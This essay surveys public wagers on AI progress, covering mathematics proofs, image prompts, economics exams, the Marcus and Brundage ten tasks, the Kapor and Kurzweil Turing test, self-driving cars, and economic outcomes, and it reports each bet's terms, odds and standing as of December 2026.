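In the comments on *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), a reader called "Fan of the Blog" claimed to have won a one-penny bet against another reader, who had doubted that anyone would resolve the hypothesis by the end of 2027. The winner declined to name the loser and let them keep the penny. The record leaves this bet out because only one party is identifiable. By the winner's account, a human proof would also have counted.

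There may well be other small wagers in comment threads. But as with AlphaGo, nobody seems to have made a proper bet on the most famous result. An optimist could surely have found someone to bet against, because a week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a solution around 2035.

| Bet | Optimist breaks even at | Time allowed | Time taken | Status | Did it settle the underlying dispute? |
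|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky against Christiano | 12% | 3 years 10 months | 3 years 5 months | Settled, July 2025 | Partly: the hardest problem remained unsolved |
| Besiroglu against Litt | 25% | 5 years | 1 year 5 months | Conceded, August 2026 | Partly: models did only some of what mathematicians do |

### Why mathematics may suit optimists

A computer can often check whether a proof is valid. Developers can therefore let a model make a huge number of attempts and then train on the ones that pass, without paying an expert to read each one. Yudkowsky, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

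Gary Marcus, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about most questions in AI, gives a similar explanation. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses how much the proof depended on Lean and its library of over two million lines of existing mathematics, which hundreds of people or more had built over years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Yudkowsky thinks AI research itself can also be tested in this way, while Marcus thinks such checking is difficult to achieve outside mathematics.

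But automatic checking can't be the whole explanation, because the Olympiad models that Google and OpenAI announced wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. The company Harmonic solved the same five problems with a system that writes formal proofs, so both approaches worked at that level.

The form of the bets also helped optimists, because someone who bets that AI will do something at least once can win despite many failures. Yudkowsky needed only one gold medal from four contests. OpenAI's model made no progress on about nine in ten of the problems it tried in October, and the release was still a success. Litt tried to rule out lucky successes by insisting on repeatable results, but even a low success rate is repeatable when each attempt costs a few hundred dollars.

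A clear definition of success, on the other hand, explains only some of the outcomes. An Olympiad medal has a cutoff score, but Litt's bet depended on one person's opinion of what belongs in a top journal. A win at chess is also easy to define, yet Levy twice won bets against the optimists.

Perhaps the dates of the bets explain their outcomes better than the subject does. The bets on games began between 1968 and 1997, when programmers still had to find the methods that would eventually win. Both mathematics bets began in the 2020s, when language models were already improving quickly and companies were spending heavily on them. The two explanations can't be separated by comparing these bets, because there is no settled mathematics bet from the earlier period and no game bet from the later one. Bets from the 2020s on tasks without a checkable answer, such as drawing a picture on request, are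 more useful for telling them apart.

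## Bets on language, images and general intelligence

No program can check a picture against a written description as reliably as Lean checks a proof, and the grade on an economics essay depends on the professor's judgment. Optimists should do worse on tasks like these if they won in mathematics because proofs are easy to check, and about as well if they won because AI was already improving quickly by the 2020s. Four bets have clear enough terms to compare, though only one has ended. The table names the optimist first.

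| Bet | Made | Deadline | Stakes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander against Vitor, on five image prompts | June 2022 | June 1, 2025 | $100 each | Settled, optimist won |
| Barnett against Caplan, on economics exams | January 2023 | January 30, 2029 | $500 each | Near-settled, optimist likely to win |
| Brundage against Marcus, on ten tasks | December 2024 | End of 2027 | $20,000 against $2,000 | Open |
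| Kurzweil against Kapor, on the Turing test | 2002 | End of 2029 | $20,000 in total | Open |

### Five pictures

In 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2. It drew objects well but had trouble arranging them. When he asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it produced most of the shapes and colors, but in the wrong combinations. It lacked what researchers call *compositionality*, the ability to combine parts into a whole as a sentence specifies.

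Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of these errors in a few months. A commenter called Vitor thought this was naive. Vitor believed the errors showed that DALL-E 2 had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem would be about as hard as building a general AI.

They agreed on five prompts, each with a style and several details to get right:

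- stained glass: a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven holding a key in its mouth
- oil painting: a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On June 1, 2025, they would give the prompts to the best model available, which Alexander could choose, and make ten images for each. A prompt counted as passed if at least one of its ten images was right in every detail, and Alexander needed three passes out of five. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would rule if they disagreed. With ten tries, a model that got a prompt right only one time in five would still have an 89% chance of passing it.

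Sources differ on the stakes. Surge AI, a company that pays people to rate the output of AI models, wrote in 2022 that Alexander stood to win $3,000, but gave no basis for that figure. Under the terms that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, the loser pays $100, and Alexander asked Vitor for $100 at the end. The record therefore uses $100 a side, so Alexander needed a 50% chance of winning to break even.

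Alexander declared victory after three months. *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* reports his scoring, which gave DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion no passes, Google's PARTI two and Google's Imagen three. PARTI got a third prompt right, but only in its eleventh image, one past the limit. Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, so if his scoring was right, a model that could win the bet existed before he made it. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and one of its three passes depended on accepting a robot in a little hat as a farmer.

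Readers protested, and Surge asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. Only the cat picture clearly passed. The raters split evenly on the best llama picture, because what Alexander took for a bell looked to some of them like a globe. Surge also showed people the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. Nobody mentioned lipstick, a farmer or a cathedral. This was a good check, because people who know a picture should contain a bell are more likely to see one. Surge's staff called themselves AI optimists and expected later models to pass soon, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

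In a second test in January 2024, Surge AI found that DALL-E 3 passed two prompts, getting nine of ten cat images and two farmer images right. Two of its astronaut images came close, but it never put the bell on or near the llama's tail. None of the 50 images from Midjourney, a rival generator, was right. Prediction market traders had given Alexander a 62% chance of getting Surge's approval by then, and some of them were furious.

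By December 2024 Alexander thought a newer version of Imagen deserved three passes, but he couldn't reach Surge's founder for a ruling, so he let the bet run. On June 1, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed all five prompts, each on the first try. Gwern agreed Alexander had won, and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Without the basketball, Alexander would still have had four passes.

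Alexander now thinks the judges were right to reject the earlier pictures, because those models got some details right by coincidence. The original terms set the test for a single day in 2025, so the 2022 pictures couldn't have won anyway. Software couldn't score this bet, and the optimist still won it with demanding human judges, which suggests that fast progress doesn't require automatic checking.

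### Marcus's objection

In 2022, Marcus thought the bet was stupid and stayed out of it. When it ended, he accepted in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won under the terms, but denied that the result showed AI had mastered compositionality. One of his two main arguments was that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained a model on them, or on many similar pictures, without giving it a general ability. The other was that GPT-4o still failed on new prompts. When he asked it for five characters on a stage, including a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear and a doctor holding a bicycle with no wheels, it got the picture wrong four times in a row.

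The first argument may be right, but there is some evidence against it. DALL-E 3 came out more than a year after the prompts were published and still failed three of them, so publicity alone had not been enough. Marcus also reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. He wrote that prompt himself, and it was about as complicated as the ones in the bet. One success is weak evidence, but memorizing Alexander's prompts wouldn't explain it.

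Marcus's stage scene is harder than anything in the bet. It has five figures, and several of them differ from how pictures usually show dogs, bears and bicycles. GPT-4o's failures on the scene therefore show that it had limits, which Alexander had already conceded. He had asked it for a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key, and it couldn't get everything right.

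Alexander and Marcus disagree about what such a limit means. Alexander thinks understanding is just matching deeper patterns, and that AI has repeatedly done things people said would require "real understanding". He compares the fox picture to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, and expects models to succeed when they can draw part of a picture, look back at the prompt and continue. He admits that he can't prove this and that the comparison is odd, because the model has access to the prompt the whole time. Marcus thinks the failures come from the way language models work. He offered Alexander a new bet and predicted that clear counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

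If Alexander is right, models should keep getting better at handling prompts with many details, whereas Marcus's view implies that unfamiliar combinations should keep causing trouble even in short prompts. The change from DALL-E 2 to GPT-4o looks more like what Alexander expected, but five prompts are too few to show that he is right.

The record lists the underlying dispute as partly settled. Vitor had thought that getting such prompts right would take something close to general AI, and GPT-4o was not that. But Alexander would have lost a bet on his original guess of a few months, because it took three years for a model to satisfy a judge.

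### Caplan's exams

In January 2023, Bryan Caplan, a professor at George Mason University, had just given ChatGPT a D on his labor economics midterm. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he compared enthusiasm for AI to mass hysteria. Matthew Barnett, who was then studying AI trends at Epoch AI, took the other side of the bet. A year earlier, Barnett had been the skeptic, offering bets against people who expected general AI soon.

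By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett picks. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades it as he would a student. Barnett wins $500 if the AI earns an A or A-minus on at least five. If Barnett thinks an exam or a grade is unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who may replace the exam with an older one. Barnett paid his $500 at the start.

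Caplan was very confident. He later wrote that he would have expected an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If the AI has a 50% chance of an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, its chance of getting at least five out of six is 7/64, or 11%. Barnett needed about a 50% chance of winning to break even.

Three months after the bet, a reader ran the same midterm through OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, and Caplan graded the answers. *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports a score of 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest in the class. Caplan at first suspected that the model had trained on his blog post about the exam. Friends assured him that it hadn't, but he checked by trying a midterm from a course he had never taught before. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports a score of 74 out of 90, the highest in the class.

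These scores were A's on Caplan's scale, which required 60 points for an A on the first exam and 50 on the second. An exam could therefore earn an A despite some bad answers. GPT-4 got 3 out of 10 on a question about licensing car mechanics because it missed a basic point about supply and demand. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded the first exam separately and also gave it an A, but wasn't yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet. Caplan's grades are stronger evidence because he stood to lose money by giving them.

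"Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote. A bigger problem may have been his choice of base rate. Even if 95% of new technologies disappoint their promoters, many still do a particular modest thing within six years. Chatbots could have fallen far short of the claims about them and still passed undergraduate economics. When Caplan announced the bet, one of his readers also objected that someone who always predicts disappointment will be right about most technologies but wrong about every one that matters.

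Caplan has not conceded, as far as his published statements show, and he has no reason to pay before the deadline. In March 2023 he wrote that he still had a 10–15% chance of winning through luck, and that inflation was reducing the value of what he would owe. Barnett's chance was therefore 85–90% by Caplan's estimate, which corresponds to roughly a 90% chance of an A on each exam, compared with about 50% three months earlier. Caplan told The Guardian (*This economist won every bet he made on the future*, 2023) that he would probably lose and was "just hoping to get lucky." Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) still described him as never having lost a bet.

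Litt and Caplan both came to expect to lose years before their deadlines, but only Litt conceded. The number of settled bets therefore depends partly on how willing losers are to concede early. The record lists Caplan's bet as near-settled, with the optimist as the provisional winner.

An A in labor economics doesn't show whether AI will deliver on its economic promises. Another reader objected that the grade is not worth much to an employer if the AI can't do the job. Caplan told The Guardian that he now expected larger economic effects, and sooner, but that his earlier expectations were so low that even ten times as much might not be huge. He also thinks new technologies take decades to spread. He said it took about 80 years after the first telephones appeared in the 1870s to get reliable calls to Europe.

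### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

The bet between Marcus and Brundage is much more ambitious. It is on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They chose four tasks that ordinary adults can do, two that need an expert, and four that only the most capable people manage. They left out anything physical, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on robots. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of artificial general intelligence.

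Brundage wins only if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of them call for work that could win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so even if AI does the other seven, it must also do one of these three.

On September 2, 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He was disputing Musk's forecast that AI would do everything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Brundage doesn't seem to have replied in public. Marcus had earlier allowed for more progress. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

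He was one of the bettors and gave his count in passing, without reviewing each task, and he was addressing a slightly different question from the one in the bet. The judges have to decide what is technically feasible at a modest cost, and the terms give the example of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A task can therefore count even if no company has built a system for it. But ten unrelated systems that could each do one task would not be enough.

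The last column below is a rough guess at what a panel would decide about the AI of December 2026.

| Task | Main difficulty | Would AI pass now? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it | No spoilers and nothing invented | Unclear |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Inferring what the text leaves unsaid | Probably |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | *New York Times* quality, with no invented facts | Unclear |
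| Learn the basics of almost any new video game | Learning within minutes or hours | Doubtful |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | No invented cases | Unclear |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Doing so reliably | Unclear |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction | Quality, with little or no human help | Doubtful |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Quality, with little or no human help | Doubtful |
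| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Little or no human help | Arguable |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form software can check | 20 successes out of 20 | Probably |

Marcus's "approximately zero" looks too low for the last task, especially since the autumn. The Riemann proof that Alpöge and Claude wrote in Lean is far longer than the formal version of an ordinary paper would be. The task differs in that the AI has to translate someone else's proof, but the parties also made it easier after Litt raised concerns about the original wording. They restricted it to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries or within a few pages of them. A perfect score is still difficult, because an AI that could translate 95% of such papers would have only a 36% chance of getting 20 out of 20.

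The same wave of results makes it arguable whether the scientific task was completed. The quasi-Riemann proof was important enough to support a claim that it was, but the model may have had too much human help, and the full Riemann proof was a collaboration. The judges would also have to decide whether mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, counts as science.

AI progress in software has been faster than at least one careful forecaster expected. In January, Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI, forecast the "time horizon" of AI on software, which is roughly the length of task that a model completes half the time. By early March the forecast already looked too low. But completing a task half the time is far from completing it "reliably", and most human programmers would struggle to write 10,000 lines without a bug.

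The evidence on games is less favorable to Brundage. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in which AI agents play a complex board game repeatedly, to see whether they learn from experience. The agents mostly struggled. They tried only a few of the many kinds of card deck available, and newer models showed no clear improvement in this. They improved only modestly when Epoch AI gave them all the strategic advice an experienced player could think of. These results are a reason for doubt, but they don't show that AI fails the bet's test, because the bet is about video games and asks only for the basics.

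The film, biography and legal tasks must all be done without inventing anything, and Marcus's first example of what machines still can't do is "not make stuff up". If he's right about this weakness, Brundage could lose all three tasks, and therefore the bet. Much depends on whether the judges would reject a system for inventing one case in a thousand briefs or only for doing so regularly.

In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected AI to manage most of the easier tasks eventually. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* links to related questions, where forecasters gave AI a 99% chance of reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance of formalizing arbitrary proofs. Yet they gave Brundage only a 17% chance of winning, when he needed 91% to break even, and some readers thought his terms too generous. That forecast is nearly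 two years old, and AI's results in mathematics since then should have raised it. Marcus still looks more likely to win, mainly because Brundage needs AI to complete at least one of the three prize-level tasks.

A Marcus win would count against the idea that optimists win simply because a bet began in the 2020s. It would fit the idea about checking somewhat better, since a proof checker can verify the task AI is closest to passing and there is no comparable way to check whether a screenplay is great. But a great screenplay is also harder to produce than a picture of a llama.

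### Kapor and Kurzweil's Turing test

The oldest of the four bets is also the hardest to judge. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under the terms in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins. Kapor argued that a machine would not understand human experience and emotion well enough to pass for a person.

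Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. Judges exchange text messages with computers and people and try to work out which are which. Turing didn't fix how long the conversations should last or how expert the judges should be, so a computer can pass an easy version without showing much intelligence. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed an easy version in 2014. Kurzweil was unimpressed and posted a transcript of his own conversation with it, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

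His bet has much stricter rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out. A committee with one member from each side and a third in the middle picks three judges and three people to compete against the computer. Each judge questions all four candidates for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. Small slips that a judge would miss in a short chat have plenty of time to show. The computer then has to succeed in two ways:

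1. At least two of the three judges must say that it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the candidates from 1 for the least human to 4 for the most. The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people.

A computer could therefore fool two judges and still fail, if they found two of the people more convincing. Even a computer that seemed exactly as human as its competitors would be equally likely to finish first, second, third or last, and only the first two places are good enough. It would pass the ranking about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favor.

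A session must include at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass, so the committee would presumably decide. It might also have to deal with a clause that excludes any judge or competitor whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, even through an external computer. Read literally, the clause could rule out a large share of the population by 2029. Kapor and Kurzweil can agree to change a rule that proves unfair or unworkable.

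Kurzweil has more than one chance, because he can call for a session before the final one in 2029 if he provides or raises the money. The Long Now Foundation doesn't have to hold more than two of these early sessions.

The other obstacle is that the computer has to pretend to be a person. It is allowed to invent a life story, but it has to maintain it for two hours with each judge while hiding how much it knows and how fast it works. Companies have little reason to build a system for this. In the comments on the Manifold question *AGI When?*, one trader argued that no one will ever train an AI to lie that well, so Kurzweil should lose on the wording. Another user had reportedly suggested that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory on the grounds that the AI was too obviously smarter than a human. Marcus and Brundage avoided this difficulty by asking what is feasible,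 but Kapor and Kurzweil require a computer to take the test.

Forecasters disagree about how much these obstacles matter. Metaculus users answering Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance in October 2025. A month later, traders on Manifold gave him between 52% and 55%, according to the listings beside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. The bet could also end without a test. The trader in *AGI When?* pointed out that Kurzweil might concede because nobody had built an AI that could lie well enough, or Kapor might concede because he had come to believe that somebody could build one.

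## Bets on robots, driving, markets and the economy

People have made few bets on what AI will do outside a computer, such as driving taxis or raising the unemployment rate, and most of those bets won't be settled for years. Skeptics' reputation for winning arguments on these questions comes mostly from predictions that optimists got wrong.

The best-known failed predictions are about driving. In September 2016, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. *Hindsight 2021* (2021) quotes this prediction next to the news that Lyft's rival Uber had sold its self-driving unit. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. The investor Kai-Fu Lee offered to eat the cars if that happened, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks agreed to eat half, according to The Next Web's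 *Why two world-renowned AI experts might have to eat a million Tesla*. Tesla had no driverless taxis at the end of 2020, but Musk had staked nothing, so his prediction does not count as a lost bet.

### Driving bets that have reached their deadlines

In early 2016, Christiano bet at even odds that driverless ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he talked to disagreed, so he made similar bets about a dozen times. He lost them all, according to *Self-driving car bets* (Christiano, 2023). The first service that might have qualified opened in Phoenix in 2022. A reader could list only eight cities where Cruise was operating or preparing to, and some of those services had waitlists or ran only at night.

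Christiano doesn't name the winners, so a strict reading of the inclusion rules would exclude these bets. The record includes them, marked as an exception, because Christiano, who lost, identified himself. Under the strict rule, the skeptics would have one fewer win. The bets share a single row because they all depended on the same few companies, although a few had tougher terms, such as covering more than half of a city's commutes. Listing them separately would count one disappointment a dozen times.

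He was the optimist here and the skeptic about the Olympiad, and he lost both times.

Christiano misjudged the date by less than McCarthy had in the first chess bet. Almost three years after the deadline, he was discussing a list of 11 US cities on the website of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, though he thought a few of them still had waitlists. If ten cities qualified by about the middle of 2026, driverless taxis took a little over ten years to reach that number instead of a little over seven, or about 40% longer. The program that beat Levy took twice as long as McCarthy had bet.

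Christiano had put the chance at 60% in April 2016. He now thinks he should have said 30–40%, since he had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field. But he thinks 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. Three people he knew who worked on self-driving cars had told him that even 50% seemed crazy. He also thinks deployment has since gone faster than most technical people expected in 2016. This is the losing bettor's own assessment, and nobody recorded what those people expected for 2026. If he is right, his opponents won the bets but were too pessimistic about what came next. The record lists the underlying dispute as partly settled.

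A second driving bet has just reached its deadline. On November 8, 2010, the journalist Timothy Lee bet Ryan Avent $500 about what cars would be able to do on the 16th birthday of Avent's infant daughter, in 2026. Under the terms in *A Bet* (Lee, 2010), Avent wins if someone without a license can legally sleep in a self-driving car while it takes them from Washington, DC, to an address in Philadelphia. The car has to be generally available to buy or hire, with nobody helping to guide it. A friend agreed to judge the bet.

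The girl had already been born when they made the bet, so her birthday has passed. Driverless taxis are still not legal in Washington. On November 12 a city council committee voted down a bill to allow them, as Bash reported in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (2026). So Lee has won under the bet's wording. Neither man seems to have announced the result, so the record lists the bet as near-settled, with Lee, the skeptic, as the provisional winner.

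Other candidates fail the inclusion rules. Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series*, asked forecasters whether driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by May 27, 2024, a question he took from the Long Bets registry. The answer was no, and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox opened its service there to the public 16 months later. The question is excluded because a question on a forecasting site has no opposing parties. Palmer, in *How I Was Wrong About Driverless Cars*, describes betting a friend a dinner that such cars would fail. He conceded after watching them drive around San Francisco without trouble, but the bet had no deadline and he doesn't name the friend.

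Settled bets on robots and jobs are even harder to find. Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones included a dishwashing robot and a test of Tesla's software, but the milestones were all parts of one larger bet. Caplan won a bet against Cowen on unemployment, but its terms had nothing to do with AI. He had bet $1 against $10 that the US rate would fall below 5% within twenty years, and it took barely two, according to Econlib (2016).

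### Two bets that end with 2026

In spring 2025 two members of an online forum bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. They are Remmelt, who expected a crash by 2029, and a trader and forecaster named Marcus, who is not Gary Marcus. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, define a crash as at least two of these three things:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion
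- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million
- Nvidia's data center revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026

Remmelt risks $5,000 to win $25,000, so he needs a 17% chance of a crash to break even. The trader, who is the optimist, needs an 83% chance of no crash. At the start, Remmelt put the chance of a crash at about 25%, and the trader put it at about 4%.

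The first two conditions can no longer be met. OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025, roughly eight times the threshold, and passed the 2026 threshold within the first two months of the year. By spring 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $30 billion. At that rate, it takes in $2.5 billion a month, six times the threshold for the whole year. Since a crash requires two of the three conditions, Nvidia's sales can no longer change the outcome.

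The sharp fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 doesn't count either, because none of the conditions involves share prices. Remmelt had wanted measures of investment, such as the number of venture capital deals in AI or Anthropic's valuation. The trader objected that interest rates or tariffs could push those down without any problem in AI, and that one huge funding round in an unrelated company could distort the totals. They compromised on revenue. A reader noticed that revenue fitted Remmelt's forecast badly, because Remmelt thought the crash would most plausibly hit investment while customers mostly kept paying for their subscriptions.

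Remmelt later lowered his estimate to about one in eight, which meant he expected to lose money on the bet, but he promised to honor it. The trader asked for payment in early 2026. The record lists the bet as near-settled and the optimist as the provisional winner. The underlying dispute remains open because Remmelt's own date for a crash was 2029 and he expected it to begin with investors.

The other bet due at the end of December is between Gary Marcus and the forecaster Nathan Young, on the progress of Waymo's robotaxis compared with Tesla's. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025) gives Marcus a 66% chance of winning and Young 27%, with the rest for some other outcome, but only eight people contributed to that forecast.

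The bet hardly divides skeptics from optimists, because AI drives the cars of both companies. Marcus has long criticized Tesla and is presumably backing Waymo. If so, the best-known skeptic in this record is betting that one company's AI will outperform another's. The two companies disagree about method. Waymo relies on expensive sensors and detailed maps, whereas Tesla hopes to need only cameras and a model trained on a great deal of driving. Waymo seems to be well ahead. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 200 million miles without a driver, while *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* reports that Tesla had to put safety monitors back in the driver's seat in some of its robotaxis. But a Waymo win would be evidence about sensors and caution more than about the speed of AI progress, so the record does not assign the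 bet to skeptics or optimists.

### The longer bets

The table names the optimist first and includes the two near-settled bets for comparison.

| Bet | The optimist wins if | Deadline | Optimist breaks even at | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avent against Lee | A driverless trip from Washington to Philadelphia is possible and legal | 2026 | 50% | Near-settled, skeptic likely to win |
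| The trader against Remmelt | AI revenue does not collapse | End of 2026 | 83% | Near-settled, optimist likely to win |
| Manheim against Grilo | US unemployment averages above 8% in 2027 | End of 2027 | 33% | Open, skeptic well ahead |
| Brynjolfsson against Gordon | US productivity grows by over 1.8% a year in the 2020s | End of 2029 | 50% | Open, optimist slightly ahead |
| Carmack against Atwood | Fully self-driving cars are on sale or for hire in a big US city | January 1, 2030 | 50% | Open, skeptic ahead |
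| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | US output per person jumps by 15% | End of 2033 | 20% | Open, no sign of the jump yet |
| Karnofsky against Caplan | World output quadruples or halves | End of 2044 | 17% | Open, too early to call |

John Carmack, a programmer known for the game *Doom*, bet Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programming site Stack Overflow, $10,000 for charity. The bet is about "level 5" self-driving, the top grade on the car industry's automation scale. *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* (Atwood) requires that the car do all the driving in all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies, and that it be commercially available in any of the ten largest US cities.

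Waymo's driverless cars already carry paying passengers in some of those cities, but they are level 4 because they drive only in areas and conditions the company has approved. A car that handled every street in Phoenix in any weather but couldn't leave the city would arguably still be level 4. To win, Carmack therefore needs either a large technical improvement in three years or a generous reading of "all conditions". A company making money from city taxis also has little reason to build a car that can handle a mountain track in snow. Atwood, who thinks everyone underestimates the difficulty of the problem, is more likely to win.

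Of the bets still properly open, the optimist is most likely to win the one between the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) gives the stakes as $400, though Brynjolfsson calls it "more of a reputational bet". Brynjolfsson, the optimist, wins if output per hour in private US businesses outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. An hour of work would then have to produce about 19% more at the end of the period than at the start.

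According to *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021), Gordon thinks the slow growth of recent decades may be permanent, and he expected at most a small gain from the shift online during the pandemic. He pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s, so Brynjolfsson needed an increase of more than 60% to win. Syverson (2026), an economist who has worked with Brynjolfsson, puts growth in the 2010s at about 1.5%. If that is right, an increase of 20% would be enough.

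Recent productivity growth has been above the target. The Labor Department reported 2.7% for 2024. According to Fortune (2026), Brynjolfsson estimated the same rate for 2025 but warned that it would take several more good periods to confirm a trend. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year before. If those figures hold for 2024 to 2026, productivity would have to average only about 1.5% growth a year over the rest of the period, including the erratic pandemic years, to meet the target. Syverson reports about the same rate for the slow 2010s.

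The bet's terms don't require AI to have caused the productivity growth, so Brynjolfsson could win even if chatbots had contributed almost nothing. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, uses a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes gains from working existing staff and machines harder. By that measure, total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labor and equipment can't explain, rose by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while measured output per hour rose by about 2.5%. A business colleague of Brynjolfsson's, in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, quotes another economist's view that any AI effect in today's figures comes mostly from the machine learning of the 2010s, because generative AI is too new to show up.

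The same problem is worse in the bet on unemployment, which began in the comments under the crash bet. Vasco Grilo, who has offered several bets against fast AI progress, proposed $10,000 against $5,000. David Manheim, a forecaster with a strong record, accepted a bet one-fifth that size. Grilo will donate $2,000 to a cause Manheim chooses if the US unemployment rate averages more than 8% in 2027. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause Grilo chooses (*I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*, Grilo, 2025).

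Grilo is well ahead. The official US unemployment rate was 4.6% in November 2025, its highest since 2021, according to Good Judgment Open's *What will be the US civilian unemployment rate (U3) for September 2026?* (2025). If it started 2027 at that level and rose steadily, it would have to pass 11% by December for the year to average 8%.

Manheim counts as the optimist because he bets on the large effect, but he described two ways he could win. AI companies could continue to do better and workers could lose their jobs to AI, or the companies could disappoint, the stock market could crash and a recession could follow. In the second case, the optimist would win because AI failed. If Manheim wins, the compiler will have to check why unemployment rose before marking the underlying dispute as settled.

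The last two bets are about the size of the economy. The MacAskill group's bet, which needs a 15% jump in US output per person, is only four months old, so its standing has barely changed. Output per person normally grows by about 2% a year, which makes a 15% jump equal to seven years of normal growth. The government's latest estimate for the third quarter of 2026 puts growth in the whole economy at an annual rate of 4.3%. That is fast by recent standards but less than a third of what MacAskill needs, even before subtracting population growth. The fast-growth side collects as soon as official data show a qualifying quarter. Tabarrok writes in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* that his remark about bets being a tax on bullshit applies to neither side, but that he would side with Moll.

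Caplan's opponent, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky expects AI to transform the world economy but doesn't know whether the result will be wonderful or terrible, so the bet covers both outcomes. According to *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* (Caplan), he gets $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan gets $1,000. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every previous 20-year period in history.

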